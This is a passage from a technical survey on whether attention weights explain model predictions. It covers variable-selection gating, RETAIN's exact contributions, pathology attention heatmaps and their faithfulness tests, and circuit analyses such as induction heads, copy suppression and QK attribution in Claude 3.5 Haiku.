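Lim and colleagues tested whether the weights needed to vary by replacing them with trained coefficients that were the same for every input. They scored forecasts of the 90th percentile, the level that the true value should stay below 90% of the time. The loss penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. With fixed coefficients, it rose by 4.1% on average over four datasets covering electricity use, road traffic, shop sales and stock market volatility. The effect was largest on the electricity data, where some variables had very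 low weights. This is direct evidence that input-dependent weights on variables can beat learned fixed ones, though the gain was modest.

The same model has sigmoid gates on its processing layers:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(y) = \sigma(W_4 y + b_4) \odot (W_5 y + b_5)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If all these gates are near zero, the layer adds almost nothing to the signal, so a network can stay simple when the data are few or noisy. Replacing these gates with ungated layers raised the loss by 1.9% on average, and by 4.1% on the volatility data, the smallest and noisiest set. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) uses a forecasting model of this kind to move the compressed state of a physical system forward in time.

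TabNet, which Arık and Pfister introduced in 2019, selects columns in several steps. At step $i$ it multiplies the columns of a table row by a mask $M_i$, processes the result, and uses what it has computed to produce the next mask:

$$M_i = \mathrm{sparsemax}(P_{i-1} \odot r_i), \qquad P_i = \prod_{j \le i} (\gamma - M_j)$$

The $r_i$ are the scores for the columns. Like softmax, sparsemax produces weights that sum to 1, but its weights can be exactly zero. Scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 give softmax weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, but sparsemax weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A zero in the mask keeps that column's value out of the step.

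The factor $P_i$ tracks how much TabNet has used each column in earlier steps. It starts at 1 for every column. If $\gamma$ is 1, the three columns in the example have factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 in the second step, which favours the column that TabNet has not yet used. A larger $\gamma$ weakens this effect and makes it easier to use a column repeatedly. Columns also compete with one another within each step. A person still sets $\gamma$ and the number of steps.

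### Layers of a language model

The residual stream of a transformer is also a weighted sum, although the weights on the layers' outputs are easy to overlook because they all equal 1. Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced these fixed weights with a softmax over earlier layers. If $v_0$ is the token vector and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, the input to layer $l$ changes from the first formula to the second:

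$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} v_i \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{e^{\,w_l \cdot \hat v_i}}{\sum_{j<l} e^{\,w_l \cdot \hat v_j}}$$

Each layer has one trained query $w_l$, which is the same for every input. The weights vary with the input because the layer outputs do. The hat on $\hat v_i$ means the network rescales the vector to a standard size before computing the score, so that a layer can't get more weight just because its outputs are large. All the queries start at zero, so the weights are equal at the beginning of training.

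The fixed sum grows with every layer, so in a deep network each new output makes up a smaller share of it, and later layers learn to produce larger and larger outputs to have any effect. Highway networks had already put input-dependent gates on depth in 2015. Each layer blends its output with the running state, weighting the new output by a gate $g$ and the old state by $1-g$. With every gate at 0.5, the latest output has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the one before that 0.125. An early layer's weight can only stay level or fall as more layers follow. A softmax over separate outputs instead lets one layer nearly ignore the output of layer 2 and the next draw on it heavily.

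The Kimi Team compared the two designs at five model sizes, with training settings chosen for the standard design. Based on their fitted curves, a standard model would need about 1.25 times as much computation to match the new one. They then trained a 48-billion-parameter model with the new design, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while a standard model with the same training scored 36.9. The gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 1.1 points, and the two models tied on a harder version of that test. In a smaller trial, softmax did slightly better than sigmoid gates, so competition between layers seems to have helped a little.

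Keeping every layer's output available takes a lot of memory in large training runs. The Kimi Team's lower-memory version adds up outputs within blocks of layers as usual and applies softmax weights only between blocks. The team's 48-billion-parameter model has 54 layers in nine blocks, so the softmax for each layer covers at most ten sources, including the token vector. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large language model that uses this design, with blocks of eight layers.

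In such models, the residual stream is no longer one running sum that every layer shares. Each layer reads its own weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs, so the effect of an early layer's output depends on both its size and the weight each later layer gives it. Tracing that output through the model requires accounting for these depth weights as well as the attention weights over tokens.

### Attention as multiplication

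All these designs multiply one computed signal by another. In *The Quarks of Attention*, Baldi and Vershynin (2022) treat this as the basic operation of attention. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies incoming signals by trained weights, adds the results and applies a function to the sum, but it never multiplies two incoming signals together. Baldi and Vershynin use "gating" only for multiplication by a signal that the network computes from the input, and they distinguish two main forms. In output gating, one neuron's output multiplies another neuron's output, which affects everything downstream of the gated neuron. In synaptic gating, one neuron's output multiplies the weight of only one connection.

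Transformers use output gating to compare a query with a key, multiplying their entries pair by pair. The resulting attention weights then control how strongly each value contributes to each output, which is synaptic gating. For $n$ positions and vectors of $m$ entries, Baldi and Vershynin count $mn^2$ output-gating operations and $n^2$ synaptic-gating operations. For a 20-token sentence with 64-entry vectors, one head thus needs 25,600 multiplications to compute its attention weights, which gate 400 connections.

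A threshold neuron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes some level and 0 otherwise. Simple filters and single threshold neurons both fail on Guyon and Elisseeff's pair of columns, where the class depends on whether two zero-or-one entries match. Two such neurons can solve the problem if one gates the other, so that their outputs are multiplied. The first outputs 1 if at least one entry is 1, the second outputs 1 unless both are, and their product is 1 exactly when the entries differ.

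An ordinary network can also solve this problem with an extra layer. Baldi and Vershynin note that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function, so the argument for gating is that it can make networks smaller and easier to train. A neuron with a separate weight for the product of every pair of 15,000 inputs would need about 112 million weights. Multiplying two weighted sums of those inputs also produces products of pairs and needs only 30,000 weights, but each pair's weight can't be set independently.

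In *Foundations of Attention Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Baldi and Vershynin measure the benefit of gating by capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions a unit can compute. When one threshold neuron gates another with the same $n$ inputs, their capacity is about $2n^2$ for large $n$. This is twice the capacity of a single threshold neuron, with twice as many weights, so multiplying the two neurons' outputs loses almost none of their combined capacity.

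*Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) proves that attention with a further gate on top can produce curved families of representations that attention without the gate cannot. Attention weights are therefore one of several ways a model uses multiplication, and a model may benefit from gates that don't appear in its attention weights.

### Attention inside a recurrent network

If attention is a form of gating, other networks with gates might be able to compute the same thing. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, proved this for linear self-attention, a simpler form that leaves out softmax and uses the raw product of query and key as the weight:

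$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t$$

The two expressions are equal but are calculated differently. The first method revisits every earlier position for each new query, while the second keeps a running sum of value-key products and multiplies it by the query. Suppose two positions have keys of 2 and 1 and values of 3 and −1, and the query is 0.5. The first method gives 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The second stores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and multiplies it by 0.5 to get the same result.

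A recurrent network can implement the second method with two sets of gates. The input gates multiply values by keys. One group of neurons sums these products over time without decay, while another holds only the current query. The output gates multiply the stored sums by the query, and a final layer adds the results. For vectors of $d$ entries, the direct construction uses $d^2 + d$ neurons, and a more compact one uses $d(d+1)/2 + d$.

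Zucchet and colleagues then tested whether training produces this solution. They trained a gated recurrent network with 100 neurons to imitate a linear attention layer with four-entry vectors. Afterwards they could delete 86 neurons without changing the output. The remaining 14 match the compact construction, with ten for the stored products and four for the query. An LSTM can also implement linear attention in theory, but the LSTMs they trained did not learn to do it effectively. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), another common design, cannot implement it because it cannot multiply keys by values.

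The proof covers linear attention, not the softmax attention in Bahdanau's translator or the original transformer. In linear attention, positions don't compete for weight, and the weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. The recurrent version also needs on the order of $d^4$ parameters, where the attention layer needs $3d^2$. Still, the two networks compute the same function, so both select from the input in the same way, but only the attention layer produces a separate weight for each position that someone could read. The recurrent network merges all earlier positions into its running sums.

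## The views for and against reading attention weights as explanations

Supporters of reading attention weights as explanations argue that the weights describe a real step of the model's computation. In a classifier with a single attention layer, the inputs can reach the output only through the weighted average that attention computes. A vector with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to that average unless the vector is very large, so the final layer can hardly use it.

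How much this proves depends on the encoder. A recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before attention is applied. If the encoder instead processes each input separately, each vector contains information about only one input, so a weight on the vector is also a weight on that input. The case for reading the weights as explanations is strongest for encoders of this kind, which two influential medical models use.

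### Exact contributions in patient records

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that predicts heart failure from a patient's earlier visits to the doctor, each recorded as a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The model's recurrent networks compute only the attention weights, and the vector for each visit depends on that visit alone. The usual design would instead run a recurrent network over the visits and apply attention to its hidden states.

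Let $x_{jk}$ be 1 if visit $j$ includes code $k$ and 0 if not, and let $e_k$ be the trained vector for code $k$. The vector for a visit is the sum of its codes' vectors, $v_j = \sum_k x_{jk} e_k$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest. One produces an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, using softmax. The other produces a list of gates $\beta_j$, one for each entry of $v_j$, with values between −1 and 1. The model combines them as

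$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j), \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot c + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are trained and a sigmoid turns the score into a risk. Replacing $v_j$ with the sum of its codes' vectors gives

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j \sum_k \underbrace{\alpha_j \; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k)\; x_{jk}}_{\text{contribution of code } k \text{ in visit } j}$$

Every term now belongs to one code in one visit, and the terms plus the constant $b$ add up exactly to the score. Each term depends on the attention weight $\alpha_j$, the gated value $\beta_j \odot e_k$ and the output coefficients $w$. In an invented example, the vectors have one entry each and $w$ is 2.

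| Code | Attention weight of its visit | Gate | Code's vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first visit | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| B, second visit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| C, second visit | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.27 |

The first visit has more than twice the weight of the second but contributes about half as much, 0.14 against 0.27. Codes B and C have the same attention weight, yet B raises the risk and C lowers it. Choi and colleagues write that $\alpha$ alone shows "which visit is influential in prediction but not why". The example suggests that $\alpha$ alone does not always show even which visit is more influential, because the gates and the output coefficients can make the visit with the larger weight contribute less.

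The design reduced accuracy very little. Choi and colleagues tested it on records of 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, covering the 18 months before diagnosis. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both scored 0.871, while logistic regression on counts of the codes scored 0.790.

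They also worked through the record of one patient, who had skin problems first and then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary disease. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed most. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%. Adding two kinds of drug for the irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered it to 21.7%, and the drugs had negative contributions. Softmax weights are never negative, so the weights alone could not have shown these negative contributions.

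The formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, although the recurrent networks compute both from all the visits. When Choi and colleagues added the drugs, the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit also shrank. That part of the drugs' effect is not included in the contributions of the drugs' own codes. The contributions are an exact breakdown of one score, but they don't predict what the score would be if a code were missing.

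### Heatmaps over tissue

Pathologists examine tissue on slides, and a scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels. Hospitals usually know the diagnosis for the slide but not which cells justify it. Multiple-instance learning handles this by treating the slide as a "bag" of small image patches with a single label. In the classic form of the method, a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is.

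In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) encode each patch separately, average the resulting vectors using attention weights, and label the average with a classifier. The attention scores come from a network like the one in Bahdanau's translator, but without the decoder state. Ilse and colleagues reasoned that in a positive bag the high weights should "ideally" fall on the positive patches, so that a doctor could see the relevant regions along with the diagnosis.

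"Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning" first tested attention weights on bags of handwritten digits, which counted as positive if they contained a 9. In an example with 13 digits, the weights picked out every 9. The paper then used 100 images of colon tissue with 22,444 labelled cell nuclei, where an image was positive if it contained epithelial cells, the cells in which colon cancer starts. The model learned only from the image labels, but in the paper's example, its heatmap closely matched the epithelial patches. Its AUC was 0.968, against 0.940 for a model that gave every patch equal weight. On a smaller set of breast cancer images, the best attention model and the equal-weight model had almost the same AUC, at 0.799 and 0.796.

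The heatmap evidence consisted of a few pictures, which could show whether the weights fell on the right tissue but not whether the prediction depended on that tissue. Attention heatmaps nevertheless became common in the field. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) still presents them as showing the regions that "most influenced the final prediction".

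Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested that reading on a large scale. They ranked the patches of each slide by their heatmap scores, divided them into 100 groups and removed the groups one at a time, rerunning the model after each removal. They did this once starting with the highest-scoring group and once starting with the lowest. If a heatmap is faithful, the output should change quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the area between the two output curves measures the difference. They argue that removing patches doesn't give the model unfamiliar input, as deleting words can, because these models already handle slides with different numbers of patches.

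They compared six kinds of heatmap and a random ranking in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two patch encoders and three model designs. Three methods did clearly better than the rest:

- "Single" runs the model on one patch at a time and uses the prediction as that patch's score. Its average rank was 1.8, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. It averaged 2.1.
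- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. It averaged 2.8.

Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in many settings attention was hardly better than the random ranking.

Single was the most faithful method overall in these models, and it doesn't depend on the attention weights. In a model like the one Ilse and colleagues built, a patch that is alone in its bag gets a weight of 1, whatever its attention score, so Single measures only how the classifier responds to the patch's vector. A heatmap of weights leaves out that response, which was a better guide than the weights.

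Attention came closer to the better methods in classification than in predicting survival or a continuous quantity. One likely reason is that attention weights have no sign. When a model predicts whether a slide contains a tumour, most of the important patches are evidence in the same direction. When it predicts survival, some patches raise the predicted risk and others lower it, and attention can weight both kinds heavily.

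In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) ran two simpler tests on nine datasets and nine model designs. They measured accuracy with Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every class equally. Keeping only the patches with the highest attention weights lowered Macro-F1 by 0.078, while removing those patches changed it by only 0.033. Li and Su conclude that the top patches are neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction.

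Their own data suggest a milder conclusion on the second point. On one dataset, 73% of the slides contained at least two separate small sets of patches that could each support nearly the same prediction alone. No heatmap could pass a test of necessity on such slides, because removing one set leaves the other. In the same analysis, keeping the eight patches with the highest attention weights reduced the predicted probability by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.18 for eight random patches and 0.02 for patches from a direct search for a sufficient set. The weights clearly contained information about which patches mattered, but the direct search found better patches.

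Another test of a heatmap is whether it finds tumours whose location is already known. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents a method that masks large regions of an image and then subdivides the regions that affect the prediction. On slides with tumours, the method distinguished tumour patches from other patches better on average than any other masking method tested, with an AUC of 0.949.

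An attention heatmap can find tumours without being faithful to the model, because the model could give tumour patches high weights and still base part of its prediction on something else. But a good tumour classifier has to rely largely on the tumour, so one would expect attention heatmaps to work best in tumour detection. *SCALE* (2026) points out that even an accurate heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which feature of the tissue affected the decision.

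### The case for using other methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions at all. In the papers they discuss, the goal is usually to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that goal. These methods usually follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point along the way, where the vectors may already combine information from several words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that people test attention against gradients when they could simply use the gradients. They add that convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

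They distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradients are 2 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to $x_1$. Multiplying each gradient by its input, which is a saliency method, gives 0.2 and 3, so most of this output came from $x_2$. The contribution formula in RETAIN is the same calculation with the attention weights and gates frozen. So even in RETAIN, the model best suited to reading attention, the exact contribution of each input comes from a saliency method in which the attention weight is only one factor.

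Gradients have a problem of their own when the output levels off. If the output equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between a baseline $b$ and the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

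With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half the path and 0 along the other half, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full output. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the result is 0. Both results are correct, but each measures the change in output from a different baseline, which the user has to choose.

A weak point in Bastings and Filippova's argument is its assumption that methods designed to be faithful are faithful. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bastings and Filippova themselves endorse no particular method, and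 they acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that deleting words can give a model unfamiliar input.

The pathology benchmark partly supports their recommendation. Two of the five alternatives to attention did about as badly as attention, so a saliency method is not guaranteed to be faithful. The other three were much more faithful in nearly every setting. A developer who wants to know which inputs mattered therefore has good reason to try an alternative to attention weights, but has to test it on the model in question.

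Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, offer two replies. The first is that a model learns attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights also explained the model without extra tools. This is a good reason to want faithful weights, but it doesn't show that anyone has them. The second is that the dispute has led researchers to develop attention with more faithful weights, which is a better reason to continue the work. Developers still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, according to Mondal and Jagtap (2026) in *In Transformer We Trust?*.

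Bastings and Filippova stress that the argument also has a limited scope. They consider the role of attention inside a model a valid subject of research, because a saliency score shows how much a word mattered but not how information from that word reached the output. They also allow that attention may suit other users and goals. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster when helped by attention that researchers had trained on human judgements.

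### What the two sides mean by "explanation"

Bibal and colleagues reviewed the work that followed Jain and Wallace's exchange with Wiegreffe and Pinter. They found that researchers from different areas used different tasks, models and definitions, often without citing one another. Some of the apparent disagreement is about what should count as an explanation.

Jain and Wallace examined whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they show what the model uses. Other researchers examined whether the weights are plausible explanations, by asking people to judge whether the highlighted words seemed relevant. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to rely on gendered words while giving those words little attention. The attention maps did not highlight the words, and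 people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

The two sides also disagree about whether an explanation has to be the only one. Jain and Wallace object that different attention weights can accompany the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation. The slides with two separate sufficient sets of patches illustrate this reply. A heatmap of either set would correctly identify enough evidence for the prediction, and would mislead only someone who took it to show all the evidence.

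Both sides agreed that attention weights should be consistent with other measures of importance. Neely and colleagues later questioned this. They compared attention with five established methods, found little agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement is a poor test. If so, we can't tell from a low correlation between attention and gradients which of the two is wrong.

Some philosophers of science argue that attention weights can't be causal explanations. Grimsley and colleagues say that a causal explanation requires changing the weights in isolation, which they think is impossible because the effect of the weights can't be separated from the rest of the network. They suggest considering non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. RETAIN's formula fits that description well because it shows exactly which terms make up a score. The formula would remain correct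 even if removing a code had an effect quite different from the size of its term.

Finally, an explanation can concern one decision or a model's general behaviour. Most of the dispute is about single decisions, such as why a classifier labelled a review negative. Bibal and colleagues also discuss studies of transformers in which particular heads regularly attend from a verb to its object or from a noun to its determiner. Such a pattern can describe what a head does across thousands of sentences, even if the head's weights in any one sentence don't explain the model's answer.

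## The view that the weights are one step in a copying mechanism

A third view comes from researchers who trace circuits, the groups of components inside a transformer that together produce some behaviour. They treat an attention head as copying information from some positions to another. The head's weights show which positions it read from, but not why it read from them or what it copied. Finding that out requires examining other parts of the head, and often earlier heads.

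### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues derived this division by multiplying out a head's matrices. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. The head multiplies $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get the value, averages the values under the weights $a_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by a fourth trained matrix, $W_O$, before adding it to the stream at position $i$. Multiplying before or after averaging gives the same result, so

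$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The score also simplifies. The query is $W_Q x_i$ and the key is $W_K x_j$, so, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$$

Two combined matrices now describe the whole head. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends to a given word. Two heads in the same layer with the same QK circuit would have identical attention weights on every input, yet one could make the attended word more likely to come next and the other less likely.

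One can also separate the two circuits by running a model twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second run uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In a model with only attention layers (and ignoring some rescaling), the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so it is exactly a sum of one contribution per token, much as RETAIN's risk score was. But because the weights are fixed in the second run, it doesn't show why they have the values they do.

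In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could express both circuits directly in terms of words. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each head an OV table of about 2.5 billion entries. The largest entries in the QK and OV tables together describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely. Separating the two circuits also causes a characteristic error. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes depends only on "keep", not on whether it attended from "in" or "at". By one summary measure, 10 of 12 heads in these small models mainly copied, making the attended token itself more likely.

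In a model with more than one layer, an earlier head can change the query, key or value that a later head computes. Elhage and colleagues conclude that attention weights are straightforward to interpret when heads act alone but can be misleading when heads combine in any of these three ways. Their main example combines heads through the key.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it makes "Sally" more likely. The simplest version needs two heads in different layers:

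1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that matches keys carrying the information "preceded by Aunt". The position of "Sally" therefore gets the highest score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position and raises its probability as the next token.

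When there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and does almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help, and the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. A later correction to their measurements showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head version was too simple even for that model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later studied how much such heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

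The attention weights show part of this mechanism. A large weight on "Sally" correctly shows which word the induction head copied. But the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" comes before it, and "Aunt" itself may receive hardly any weight from that head. The previous-token head does attend to "Aunt", but its weights show only that it attends one word back, not that a later head depends on the result.

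Gradients can miss the same step. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the softmax has levelled off, so a small change to the key barely changes the weight. A gradient method may then assign little importance to the first "Aunt", although the head would not have attended to "Sally" without it. This weakens the advice to use gradients instead of attention, at least for questions about how a head selects the position it attends to.

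### Attention that makes a word less likely

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. This head does the reverse of copying. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war". A heatmap of its weights would highlight "love" as strongly as a copying head's would.

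Both circuits support this account. In the OV circuit, attending to a token put that token among the ten the head suppressed most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the direction the model uses to predict each token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key was the best match in 95.72% of cases. These tests use idealised inputs, but the OV result largely held on web text, where a token the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

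To find how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything from its direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They compared this with mean ablation of the whole direct effect:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when nothing remains. The result was 76.9%. Most of the loss came from the OV side, since limiting the head to suppressing the words it read kept 81.1% of its effect, while limiting it to reading strongly predicted words kept 95.2%. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and they found only partial evidence of the same mechanism in other models.

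Copy suppression also accounts for some of the compensation that makes ablation hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues examined this with a sentence that names John and Mary and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy "John" to the output, and two suppressing heads partly counteract them. Ablating the copying heads leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, so the output changes less than one would expect. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation in this task. The rest came largely from backup heads, which begin copying the name after the ablation.

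### Why a head attends where it does

The QK circuit gives one score for each pair of positions, and the same score can arise for different reasons. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces QK attribution, a method that divides the score into parts. The method first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, although they are unlike the columns of a data table. They give each feature a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", by looking at the text where it is active.

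Suppose feature $f_m$ has strength $u_m$ at the query position, and feature $g_n$ has strength $t_n$ at the key position. Substituting the two sums into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n u_m t_n\; f_m^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, g_n \;+\; \text{terms for bias and error}$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms sum exactly to the score. The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder did not capture.

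Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of match contributed independently to the score for "Sue". This table illustrates the result with invented numbers.

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.5 | 0.1 |
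| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The score is 4.1, and it would still be 2.5 without the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side. A reader who saw only the attention weight could not distinguish these two reasons for attending to "Sue".

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an earlier method from the same team had shown only that the model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". QK attribution showed that the heads' scores combined a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. It also showed that, in an earlier step, features for a first name at the first "Sally" matched features on "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name, and the heads involved carried the information about "Aunt" forward.

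To test the first result, Kamath and colleagues turned down the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where a selected group of heads computed their attention scores. The heads' values still contained "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead, so the features affected the answer by directing attention. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they needed less than half as many, which suggests that those other heads had been compensating.

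Another prompt asked in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". A small group of heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B with a feature at the end of the prompt that represented being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads also attended, more weakly, to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues turned down the "correct answer" feature on option B, and in further runs also added it to option A or option C. The model's answer changed in ways that supported their account. They could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

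That mechanism can't be the whole explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models can't always mark each option as correct or incorrect, and that they seem to use similar heads whether or not they can. For example, if the options come before the question, a model that reads from left to right can't mark any of them as correct as it reads them. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, describe a two-stage computation in which models select the content of the winning answer and then connect it to its letter. Feature pairs can also reduce a score, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes cases where negative terms lower such heads' attention to the correct answer.

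Knowing where a model attends may reveal little, as a prompt about bananas shows. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Different heads attend from the colour to "banana" in each case. One group attends when the colour fits and outputs a signal that the property is plausible, while the other attends when the colour doesn't fit and outputs a signal that the statement is discordant. A heatmap that averaged over all heads could highlight "banana" equally for both answers. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The first group also responded to correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, and the second to incorrect ones.

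QK attribution explains scores, but attention weights also depend on the competing scores. If "Sue" scores 4.1 and the only alternative scores 2.1, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. If the alternative also scores 4.1, the weight falls to 0.5, even though every number in the table above stays the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but a person still has to look through them to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else.

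Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divided scores in a different way, without an autoencoder, in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about, and compare queries and keys where it matches with those where it does not:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

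The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the property lies in the queries and keys. In heads that pick out the fruits or the animals from a list, one direction was enough for each of five categories. Swapping the parts of two keys along these directions moved much of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, while swapping random parts moved much less. Some attention didn't move, so the heads must also use something that the chosen directions don't capture. Researchers must know in advance which property to look for, but the results agree with those from Haiku in showing that a score can be split into meaningful parts and that changing these parts moves attention.

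### What heads do across ordinary text

A head's behavior on one prompt may be only a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for examining a head across a large collection of texts, and uses it on four types of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

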